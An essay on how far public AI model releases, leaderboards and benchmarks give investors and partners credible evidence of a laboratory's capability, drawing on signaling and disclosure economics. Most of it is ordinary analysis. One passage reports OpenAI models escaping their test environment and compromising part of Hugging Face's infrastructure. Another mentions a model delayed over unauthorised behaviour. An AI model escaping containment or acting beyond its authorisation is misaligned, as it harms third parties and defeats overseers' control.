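# Public AI model releases as evidence of capability for investors and partners

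## What investors cannot see, and how economics explains credible evidence

AI laboratories depend on outsiders for the money and hardware to train their models. Investors buy their shares, chipmakers and cloud providers commit equipment, and large customers sign contracts. These outsiders want to know how capable a laboratory's current models are and how capable its next ones will be, but the laboratory knows far more about both than they do. Economists call this gap in knowledge an information asymmetry.

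A public release narrows the information gap because outsiders can try the model themselves. Laboratories rarely release models only to provide evidence. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discussed whether laboratories would release models able to automate AI research. Their most common reason for expecting a release was that laboratories need revenue and investors' funding, and holding a model back is expensive. A release made for revenue still produces evidence that investors and partners use. How much they should conclude from it depends on what makes evidence credible, which economists worked out in some detail between about 1970 and 1982.

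### Who needs the evidence

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought most of the interested parties into one transaction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each and raised about $119.5 billion including a private placement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The placement was for cornerstone investors, large buyers who commit before the public sale. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, named Google, Nvidia and AMD as the leaders of that group, which also included Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. Nearly all of these companies make chips or run cloud services, so Anthropic's suppliers were also buying its shares. Anthropic's IPO filing also disclosed almost $900 billion of computing commitments with partners.

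These parties do not all need the same evidence. A venture fund often invests before there is a product and cannot easily sell its stake afterwards. A public shareholder can sell on any trading day but sees only public information. Chipmakers and cloud providers build capacity years ahead and bear part of the loss if the laboratory does not need it or cannot pay. A large customer may not care which laboratory is ahead, as long as the model does the customer's work reliably.

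Outsiders can observe some facts about a laboratory fairly easily, such as its revenue. Dina reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month. That is good evidence that people will pay for the models already on sale, but much weaker evidence about the next model. Outsiders do not see current or failed training runs, or how far the best internal model is ahead of the one on sale. Some of the researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* described laboratories keeping their most advanced systems for themselves while selling restricted models or distilled ones (smaller models trained on a stronger model's outputs).

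The gap between what a laboratory knows and what outsiders can see may be widest just before a major release. *Real Option AI* (2025) describes laboratories that stay quiet for long periods, issue small updates, and occasionally move to a new base model. Its theory predicts that a laboratory publishes fewer performance and safety figures just before a major release, and then many more.

Regulators do not supply the information investors lack. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on its accuracy or adequacy. Even perfect knowledge of the models would not settle the price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reported that investors in the offering also worried about spending, debt, regulation and whether growth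 would turn into profit. The models' capability does, however, affect most of these other concerns.

### Forms of release

A public release lets the general public use a model through a product such as a chat application, a paid interface that other software can call, or downloadable weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and the US government restricted it within days, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported. Laboratories can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

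An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone may download and run. Testers who have the weights can keep the model fixed, repeat a test a year later and measure what the model costs to run. If they use a paid interface instead, they see only the model's outputs and have to trust that the laboratory has not changed the system behind them.

In a limited preview, a laboratory lets chosen investors, partners or testers use an unreleased model, usually under a confidentiality agreement. This practice, generally called selective access, can serve purposes other than raising money. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory whose release policy determines the abilities of both the attackers and the defenders of computer systems. In the paper's model, the defenders' welfare depends on their lead over the attackers. A preview for defenders creates that lead,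 while a public release removes it because both sides get the same tool.

A leaderboard publicly ranks models by test scores or users' votes. In June 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #173* that Claude Opus 4.8 was the best available model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which ranks by test scores. The same newsletter covered a new test built on a puzzle game, where Opus 4.8 did poorly and lost to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open-weight GLM 5.2. A high rank reflects performance on a particular set of tests, and a buyer whose work resembles a different set may learn little from it.

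### Cheap talk

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" when it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Suppose investors would value a strong laboratory at $10 billion and a weak one at $4 billion if they could tell them apart. The strong laboratory announces that its next model will lead the field. A weak laboratory would gain $6 billion if investors mistook it for a strong one, so it makes the same announcement. Investors who understand this incentive learn nothing from either announcement.

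If half the laboratories are strong and investors cannot tell which, they offer every laboratory the average value, $7 billion. Economists call it pooling when strong and weak laboratories look alike and get the same price. A strong laboratory's owners may refuse to sell shares at a valuation $3 billion below what the laboratory is worth. If they stay away, the average quality of those still selling falls, and the price falls with it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) calls this the lemons problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the used-car market.

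Talk can sometimes be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models an informed sender advising a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into bands and reports only which band the truth lies in. How much the receiver learns depends on how closely their interests agree. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when interests coincide, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything, and when one side's gain is the other's loss, talk conveys no information.

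A laboratory selling shares wants the highest price however good its models are, so its general claims deserve little weight. Its interests overlap more with those of a chipmaker planning deliveries, since both lose if the laboratory orders far more hardware than it can use. The chipmaker might therefore believe a rough statement, such as "we will need about twice as much next year", even though it would not believe a precise one.

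### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could learn about workers whose ability they cannot see. In his example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. Education does not raise anyone's output, but *y* units of it cost an able worker *y*/2 and a less able worker *y*. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else.

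A less able worker stays out of education if 1 is more than 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. An able worker gets educated if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, only the able get educated. Employers' belief that education goes with ability is then correct, so it persists. Economists call this outcome separating.

The argument depends on education costing some people more than others. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers could infer nothing from it. An expensive action is therefore a signal only if it costs more for those who lack the quality being signaled.

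The laboratories from the previous example can now choose whether to release a model. Suppose investors assume that any laboratory that releases one is strong and any that doesn't is weak. Releasing a competitive model costs the strong laboratory $1 billion, while the weak one would have to spend $7 billion to release one that looked as good.

| Laboratory | Value if taken for strong | Cost of release | Net gain from releasing | Value if silent |
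|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Weak, imitation expensive | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Weak, imitation cheaper | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

*All figures in billions of dollars.*

If a release costs the weak laboratory $7 billion, it does not release, because it would gain only $6 billion. Only the strong laboratory releases, and investors are right to pay it $10 billion. If the weak laboratory's cost falls to $5 billion, perhaps because it can distil a rival's model, it releases too, and investors can no longer use a release to tell the two apart.

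Investors will notice and stop paying $10 billion for every release. Whether every laboratory keeps releasing then depends on how many are strong. A weak laboratory gets $4 billion by staying silent, and a release costs it $5 billion, so it releases only if the average value exceeds $9 billion. That requires more than five laboratories in six to be strong. If nine in ten are strong, the average is $9.4 billion and every laboratory releases, since silence would mark it as weak, but nobody learns anything from the releases. Spence found the same possibility in the job market, where a qualification can remain a firm requirement while conveying no information.

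If only half of the laboratories are strong, the weak ones cannot all release, because the average would be 7 and they would be left with 2. In one stable outcome, every strong laboratory releases, along with one weak laboratory in five. Five in six releases then come from strong laboratories, investors pay 9, and weak laboratories do equally well by releasing or staying silent. A release is still evidence of strength, but weaker evidence than if only strong laboratories released.

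Two of Spence's qualifications apply to AI. First, a difference in cost is necessary but not sufficient, because the signal must also be available in a size the strong laboratory can afford. If a release cost the strong laboratory $6.5 billion and the weak one $12 billion, neither would release. Second, Spence distinguished signals, which people can choose to acquire, from indices, which they cannot alter. A laboratory's record of past releases may be informative, but it is now an index because the laboratory can no longer change it.

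The model assumes that all investors are equally ignorant, which is false of a group that includes both Nvidia and small shareholders. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) lets some buyers judge quality directly, though imperfectly. In its equilibrium, some high-quality sellers skip the signal and sell to the better-informed buyers, who profit from their expertise. In the numbers above, a strong laboratory nets $9 billion by releasing. It would do better to accept $9.2 billion from an expert who recognised its strength without a release, and the expert would get a laboratory worth $10 billion.

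### Verifiable disclosure

Evidence that costs almost nothing to provide can also be credible if the receiver can check it. Grossman used the example of a diamond seller who states a stone's weight. Anyone with a scale can test the statement, so the seller gains nothing by lying. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is cheap talk because it is too vague to test.

A seller who cannot lie can still stay silent. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and independent work by Grossman showed why silence may not help the seller. For example, suppose four laboratories have models that would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a test that investors can rerun. Investors know the four scores, but not which laboratory's model would get which.

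1. If all four keep quiet, investors assume the average, 60. The laboratories with 90 and 70 do better by publishing.
2. Investors now know that a silent laboratory has 50 or 30, and they assume 40. The laboratory with 50 publishes.
3. Only the laboratory with 30 is still silent, and investors know its score as surely as if it had published.

Buyers treat silence as bad news, which pushes every seller except the worst to disclose. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman gave the example of a box of apples. If a seller states that the box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

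The result depends on strong assumptions. Milgrom pointed out that in his model the buyer can detect concealment, and so can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Unravelling can be incomplete when investors are unsure what evidence a laboratory has, or when disclosure would help its rivals. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few items of data. The seller then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. Investors can reasonably read a launch announcement with a dozen test scores in the same way.

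To interpret a signal, an investor needs a fair idea of what the action costs strong and weak laboratories, and will misread it if imitation has become cheaper without the investor noticing. A disclosure is useful only if the investor can run the check and the check measures the right thing. Much evidence falls between a pure signal and a pure disclosure. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as two ends of a continuum, with lies that are possible but costly in the middle.

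### What kind of evidence a release is

A public release combines the two mechanisms. It may be credible because a weak laboratory could not afford to fake it, or because anyone can test the model. The first reason depends on the second. In the example, imitation would cost the weak laboratory $7 billion because people would test whatever it released. If nobody did, it could release a poor model with a confident announcement for almost nothing. Imitation also becomes cheaper when a laboratory can tune a model to the tests that people happen to run.

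How well a private test can replace a public release depends on which mechanism matters more. If a release persuades investors mainly because they can test the model, a laboratory could let them test it privately and avoid the expense of serving the public and the risk of exposing the model to rivals. If it persuades them because the laboratory has accepted expenses and risks that a weaker one could not bear, a private test is a poorer substitute. Under either mechanism, the evidence is about the released model, and any conclusion about an unreleased one requires a further inference.

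### Capability and intentions

Much of the writing on signals in AI concerns a different quality, namely whether a developer or a government means what it says about safety. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. It lists four kinds:

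- Tying hands means making a public commitment, for instance to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are ones the sender accepts from the start, such as building facilities for testing.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of a system.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

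A promise of careful testing doesn't show that a laboratory's models are good. A weak laboratory can make that promise as easily as a strong one, and perhaps more easily, because it has less to lose by delay. Spence noted in a footnote that the cost of a signal may fall with one kind of ability and not with another, so the same qualification can be informative for some jobs and useless for others. Similarly, a signal of careful intentions has to cost a careful developer less than a careless one, regardless of their technical ability.

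An action that is evidence of a company's good intentions can also hide its capability. Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released one of similar capability. This counts in favour of its intentions, since a company bent on being first would have found the delay much harder to accept. But an investor who had not seen the model could not have told whether Anthropic was delaying a release or had nothing to release.

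## The case that a public release is the most credible evidence

When a laboratory shows an unreleased model to an investor, it can usually choose who tests the model, which tasks they try and how long they have. It gives up most of that control when it releases the model to the public. Customers, academics and rivals can then try tasks that the laboratory never considered, for as long as the model is available. Rivals have a particular interest in publicising any weakness they find.

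A public release is also a much harder test to prepare for. A laboratory might tune a model to a few hundred known questions, but not to everything that millions of people will ask. Some of these people will test badly or report unfairly, but their errors are unlikely to all favour the laboratory, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test.

### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The results of testing a released model are close to common knowledge, which matters to investors in practice.

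Suppose a private demonstration convinces a fund that a laboratory is worth $10 billion. The laboratory will need more money within a year, and the fund expects other investors to provide it. If those investors haven't seen the demonstration, they may value the laboratory at only $7 billion, the average in the earlier example. The fund then has good reason not to pay much more than $7 billion today. After a public release, the fund knows that later investors can see the same results.

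Suppliers and investors also depend on each other. A cloud provider may build data centres for a laboratory only if it expects investors to fund the laboratory, and investors may provide funding only if they expect the laboratory to get the computing power. Both could be convinced that the model is good and still hold back because each doubts that the other will commit. Separate demonstrations would not remove that doubt, since neither side would know what the other had seen. The laboratory could invite both to the same demonstration, but it could not invite every future customer, engineer and shareholder.

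An investor who is good at judging AI models may prefer private evidence, because the expert buyers in Kurlat and Scheuer's economic model lose their advantage once everyone can see the quality. Making quality public therefore helps the laboratory more than it helps its best-informed backers.

### Evidence from paying users

A private tester can miss failures that are rare but serious. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, an investor who tries 500 tasks has about a 95% chance of seeing none, while customers who run a million tasks will see about 100. A bank deciding whether to automate its payments may care more about how often these mistakes happen than about a few points on a test.

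A public release also shows whether customers will pay for the model, at what price, and whether they will renew after three months, which an investor cannot learn from a test score. Prices can give a rough idea of what the model costs to run, provided that the laboratory is not selling below cost to win customers. But revenue partly reflects a laboratory's sales force and existing customers, so a laboratory with a good model and few sales staff may look worse than it is.

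A laboratory's revenue can be a poor measure of how widely its open-weight models are used. In *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026), Jamison and Yu distinguish between developers' costs for closed and open models. Developers pay a closed model's owner for access, but with an open model they mainly pay for computing power, often to a cloud provider that has no connection with the owner. An open-weight model can therefore have many users and earn its laboratory very little. Investors can look at downloads instead, but a download is weaker evidence than a purchase because it costs the user almost nothing.

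### Which costs fall harder on a weak laboratory

Some downsides of a release are greater for a weak laboratory, as Spence's condition requires, but others are greater for a strong one.

Serving a model to the public often costs a weak laboratory more per user, because it needs more computation to produce answers of the same quality. But the total cost grows with the number of users, so a strong laboratory with a popular model may face the larger bill, even if its customers cover it. A weak laboratory can also avoid most of the cost by publishing the weights and leaving others to run the model, or it may have a rich backer who is willing to pay.

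A public release is more likely to be received badly if the laboratory is weak, although a strong laboratory has more reputation to lose. The expected loss is the probability of failure multiplied by the amount lost. For example, a weak laboratory with an 80% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected loss of $800 million, compared with $200 million for a strong laboratory with a 5% chance of losing $4 billion.

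**Exposure to distillation.** Rivals gain more by copying a strong model than a weak one, so a release is riskier for a strong laboratory. If this were the only consideration, a release would be a sign of weakness. Jamison and Yu cite work by Habibi (2025), who found that the incentive to release open models may decline as their quality approaches the frontier. A strong laboratory may still accept the risk if it expects to be selling a better model before rivals finish copying this one. The release is then some evidence about the next model, which investors usually cannot see, though the laboratory may have underestimated its rivals.

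A careless laboratory is likely to have more safety incidents, but each incident can do more harm when the model is capable. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible because the model was so good at cybersecurity tasks, and gave access to chosen technology partners instead. A laboratory with a weaker model would not have had this reason to withhold it from the public.

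Keeping a model private does not remove the risk either. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Only the extra risk from public use should count against release.

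Rivals learn from a release which abilities are achievable and get some idea of what they cost to provide. This hurts a leading laboratory more than one with few secrets worth protecting. If the harm is large enough, the leader will prefer not to release its model.

Of the burdens a release brings, the risk of public failure most clearly falls harder on a weak laboratory. The case for release therefore depends mainly on testers exposing bad models, and much less on how much the laboratory spends. Theory gives some support for this ranking. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who use AI to produce work that makes them look able. In the least burdensome outcome that separates the more able from the less able, the more able use hard evidence first, and add burdensome work only when the hard evidence they can supply would not deter imitators. If the same holds for laboratories,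 a strong one should want a release for the testing it brings and regard most of the expense as a drawback.

### Releases that pay for themselves

A release also earns revenue, so its net cost to a strong laboratory may be negative. It can still be a costly signal, because Spence's condition depends on how that cost differs between strong and weak laboratories, not on whether the strong one loses money.

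Suppose the strong laboratory, worth $10 billion, spends $2 billion serving its model and collects $3 billion from customers. It would release the model even if no investor were watching. The weak laboratory, worth $4 billion, releases the poor model it already has instead of trying to build one as good as the strong laboratory's. It does so at a net cost of $0.5 billion and hopes that investors will not notice the difference.

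If nobody tested the model, this would work. The weak laboratory would end up with $9.5 billion, against $4 billion if it stayed silent. Now let *p* be the probability that testers expose the model as poor before the laboratory sells its shares. Suppose exposure leaves the laboratory worth $3 billion, a little less than if it had stayed silent, because customers trust it less. In billions of dollars, its expected payoff from releasing is

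10(1 − *p*) + 3*p* − 0.5 = 9.5 − 7*p*.

The weak laboratory expects less than $4 billion from releasing if *p* is above about 0.79. If testers have a 90% chance of exposing a poor model in time, it expects $3.2 billion and stays silent. The strong laboratory releases and gets $11 billion, including its $1 billion profit, as long as testers don't mistake its model for a poor one.

Investors get better evidence from a release if they can wait a few months before buying. If a laboratory sells shares the day after a launch, testers may have had only a 50% chance of exposing a poor model. A weak laboratory would then expect $6 billion from releasing, and investors could no longer assume that every laboratory with a new model is strong.

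Jamison and Yu used data from Hugging Face to study why owners of open models make them as open as they do. They found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They explain the rest by later benefits, which come as outside developers adapt the model, the owner learns from their work and builds a better successor, and the successor attracts more developers.

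These estimates concern how open a model is, so they do not give the cost of releasing a closed model through a paid interface. Jamison and Yu chose cost figures that fitted the owners' observed decisions rather than measuring the costs of openness directly. They then worked out how large the future benefits had to be for those decisions to make sense. If some owners opened their models partly to impress investors, this method could count that motive as a benefit from future developers.

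### Buhai's model of release timing

The discussion so far has treated a release as a single decision. The economist Sebastian Buhai, in *Real Option AI*, models a firm that repeatedly decides when to upgrade its product and when to publish information about it.

A single number, *z*, describes the firm's technical and reputational state. It changes randomly over time and only the firm can see it. Outsiders get occasional readings of *z*, each with some random error, and use them to update an estimate, *m*. The firm chooses how often these readings appear, and pays more to publish more often. If outsiders' uncertainty about *z* has variance *v*, and a new reading *y* has error variance *s*, their new estimate is

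(*m*/*v* + *y*/*s*) / (1/*v* + 1/*s*).

Suppose outsiders estimate a laboratory's capability at 50, with a variance of 100, and then get a reading of 70. If the reading's error variance is also 100, their estimate rises to 60. If it is only 25, their estimate rises to 66. One advantage of a public release, then, is that independent testing may produce more accurate readings than the laboratory's own announcements, so outsiders can reasonably change their estimate by more. Buhai's model does not include this difference, because it treats all readings as honest and equally accurate.

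The firm can upgrade with a cheap, easily reversed "patch", such as a small adjustment to a model or a change in price, or with a more expensive "pivot" that is harder to reverse, such as a move to a new base model. It does nothing while *z* stays between two trigger points. It patches when *z* falls to the lower one, which raises *z* again, and pivots when *z* rises to the upper one. A pivot lowers *z*, so *z* cannot simply mean model quality. Outsiders learn of either upgrade only from later readings.

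Near each trigger, the firm stops publishing for a short time. Unlike the silent sellers in Milgrom's model, it announces this quiet period in advance, so outsiders do not hold the lack of news against it.

The firm also goes quiet when a buyer is close to adopting the product. If outsiders' estimate is already rising towards the level at which the buyer will adopt, another good reading can bring the date forward only slightly, while a bad one could delay it a long way. Buhai gives this argument for the silence but assumes the silence itself, and then derives the level at which the buyer adopts. For example, suppose the buyer would break even at an estimate of 40, and the estimate is drifting towards 80, closing the gap at a rate of 30% a year. If the buyer discounts future gains at 10% a year, the adoption point in Buhai's simplest case is

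(0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 40) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 70.

The buyer could adopt profitably at 41, but expects to do better by waiting while the estimate rises.

The result about the two triggers is less secure. Buhai offers a proof that suitable triggers exist under fairly general conditions. The proof requires a graph of the firm's value against *z* to be flat at four points: the two triggers and the two levels to which upgrades move *z*. In the paper's simplest illustration, with constant payoffs, drift and volatility, the value is a constant plus multiples of two exponentials. Such a curve is flat at one point at most, unless it is flat everywhere, in which case no upgrade would be worth its cost. The illustration satisfies the theorem's stated conditions, so the theorem needs stronger ones. Requiring payoffs to vary with *z* might be enough. The paper also uses this illustration to argue that higher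 upgrade costs make the firm wait longer. That is plausible, but the illustration does not establish it.

Buhai predicts that published figures will drop before a major release, that patches will cluster after one, and that published performance will settle around two levels, one after patches and another after pivots. Buhai also predicts that debt will have little effect on the timing of patches that a new owner could cheaply reverse, but may distort the timing of pivots. The paper describes how to test these predictions but does not test them.

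Even if the predictions hold, they will not show that releases separate strong laboratories from weak ones, because Buhai assumes that *z* follows the same process in both. Buhai's model is more useful for showing why investors should not treat every quiet period as bad news. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported a different reason for a quiet period, which OpenAI gave when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. If that explanation was right, the delay had little to do with weak capability, but investors without access to the model had to rely on OpenAI's account.

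### Releases made for other reasons

A public release can be evidence of capability even if the laboratory's only aim is to make money. Spence pointed out that a person acquiring an education "need not think of himself as signaling". People may study because they enjoy it or want the status, and Spence added these benefits to the higher wage. Revenue can be treated the same way, as another benefit of releasing a model.

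A company's decision to release a model is stronger evidence of capability if a weak laboratory with the same motive would have been less likely to make it. If customers pay only for good models, a weak laboratory has less to gain from a release, so the profit motive helps investors tell strong laboratories from weak ones. If a company can add a mediocre model to office software that millions of people already buy, it may earn nearly as much as it would from a good one. Its decision to release is then weak evidence of the model's quality, although users can still test the model.

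It is harder to work out why released models and valuable laboratories go together. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) compares a market where education only reveals ability with one where it also makes everyone more productive. In both, the people who find education easier get more of it and earn more, so an observer sees the same pattern of schooling and pay. To tell the markets apart, the observer would need to know how productive people would have been with a different amount of education. Spence thought both effects were probably present in practice.

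A release may reveal that a laboratory is strong, or make it stronger by bringing in revenue and lessons from users. An investor buying shares after the release may not need to know which, since the laboratory is worth more either way. The difference matters more to an investor deciding whether to back a laboratory that has not released anything. That laboratory may already be as good as its rivals if releases mostly reveal strength, and a private test might show this. But if releases mostly create strength, it still lacks some of what makes its rivals valuable, however well its model does in the test.

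## The case that releases and rankings mislead

A release persuades investors mainly because outsiders can test the model and show if it is weak. But most investors look at rankings and test scores instead of testing the model themselves, and laboratories can raise these in several ways without building a better model. Sceptics also argue that even accurate scores can mislead, because the released model may be well behind the laboratory's best one or may owe much of its ability to a rival's model.

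### How votes become ratings

Critics have studied LMArena's Chatbot Arena more closely than any other leaderboard. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the resulting scores.

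A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks chess players and sports teams. It gives every AI model a rating and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on *d*, A's rating minus B's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The leaderboard's software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes between them. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of those votes, and a 10-point lead only about 51%. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the method rates A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of the votes between them, even if no one has compared the two directly.

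*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail the assumptions behind these predictions. Preferences have to be consistent, so that if model A beats B and B beats C, A also tends to beat C. Chains of contests have to connect all the models. The third assumption, which private testing violates, is that the votes behind each rating are a fair sample of that model's performance.

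Even a fair sample of votes leaves random error in a model's rating. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error after *n* votes is roughly 347/√*n* points, ignoring ties and errors in the opponents' own ratings. After 1,200 votes, it is about 10 points.

### Publishing the best of many

Suppose a laboratory enters several variants of a model under false names, waits for the votes, and publishes only the variant with the highest score. If every variant has a true rating of 1200 and each score has a standard error of 10, the best score will usually be above 1200, because the laboratory has picked the luckiest variant.

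| Variants tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 5 | 1212 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 20 | 1219 |
| 50 | 1222 |

In practice the variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20, the highest score among ten will average about 1234. Around 28 of those 34 extra points reflect voters' real preference for the top-scoring variant, and around 7 are luck. New votes will gradually remove only the points due to luck.

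Singh and colleagues looked for this practice in records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard in the weeks before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

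How much this inflates a score is in dispute. The paper says that in its simulation, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points and testing 20 adds about 50. These results can't both be right, because the expected best score never falls when a laboratory tests more variants. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the size of the effect depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

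LMArena's estimate is plausible as a measure of luck, since the rough formula above gives about 14 points for the same case. But the estimate leaves out the gain from choosing among variants that differ in quality, which LMArena considers legitimate because it helps laboratories find their best models. An investor may disagree, because a laboratory that picks the best of 27 variants by Arena votes has learned which one Arena voters like, and a rival that entered a single model could not do this.

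Singh and colleagues also tried the method. They entered the same small model twice without telling LMArena, and it scored 1069 under one name and 1052 under the other, with four models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so nothing unusual had happened. That is correct, but it also means that a gap of this size in the rankings can reflect no difference between the models. Two variants of a larger model, both of which had looked like candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

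Much of the remaining dispute is about fairness. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they believed that only some companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that anyone could submit as many models as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It promised that if a laboratory had tested more than 10 variants at once, the score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, which would remove most of the effect of luck.

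Frequent testing also gives a laboratory more of the voters' requests to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. They also trained versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the data's share of the training mixture from nothing to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tasks showed little benefit. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment does not show how many points a laboratory could gain on the Arena itself. It does show that a model can improve a great deal on one kind of test and hardly at all on others.

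### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 turned these concerns into a public dispute. The announcement, which Willison reproduced, reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. That score ranked second on the leaderboard, but Meta released the weights of a different version.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. It fell to fifth place when LMArena adjusted the ratings for length and style. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters, and announced that it would change its rules, as Willison recorded. Meta denied having trained on test questions and blamed uneven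 results on services that were still setting the models up.

The drop from second to 32nd exaggerates how bad the released model was. The Decoder noted that scores on the leaderboard were often close together, and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points, one behind GPT-4o and four behind the best DeepSeek model on its chart. Maverick did much worse on long documents. It scored 28.1% on a test of whether models could follow a complicated story of about 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

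The ranking would have misled investors for about a week, but by mid-April people's tests of the released model gave a fairly accurate picture. The episode therefore counts against launch-day rankings more than against releases. It took a release to expose the problem, because nobody could have compared the two versions if Meta had kept the weights private and sold access only to the experimental one.

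### Contaminated and faulty tests

Tests with fixed questions do not depend on voters' preferences, but they can be contaminated, meaning that a model's training data included the questions or answers. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of programming ability. Its 500 tasks came from real bugs in 12 public software projects. For each task, a model receives the code and a description of the bug, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests.

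OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, although three experts had approved each one in 2024. In one task, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair with a different name would fail. In others, the tests covered faults that the description left out.

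The audit concentrated on difficult tasks, so the rate for the whole test is probably much lower. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, or 16.4% of the whole test. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best published result was already 80.9%. By then, most of the points the leading models could still gain were in tasks that an honest programmer might not be able to pass.

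GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, but a model that had seen the answers could pass them. In at least one case, its written reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task test, while the best score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. OpenAI did not show that GPT-5.2 had remembered all 31 answers, but the comparison suggests that a model could gain a small lead without being much better at programming.

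OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so from a task's ID alone. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone cheated, since the projects are public and most laboratories train on public code. Contamination also makes weak and strong laboratories harder to tell apart, because both can learn the same answers.

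Laboratories can also choose how to run a test. Reiter (2025), an evaluation researcher, described an outside attempt to reproduce the SWE-bench Verified result for OpenAI's o1 model that produced a much lower score than OpenAI's. According to Reiter, OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that was perhaps defensible but made comparison with other models meaningless. When an investor compares two laboratories' own figures, the difference may therefore reflect how the tests were set up rather than what the models can do.

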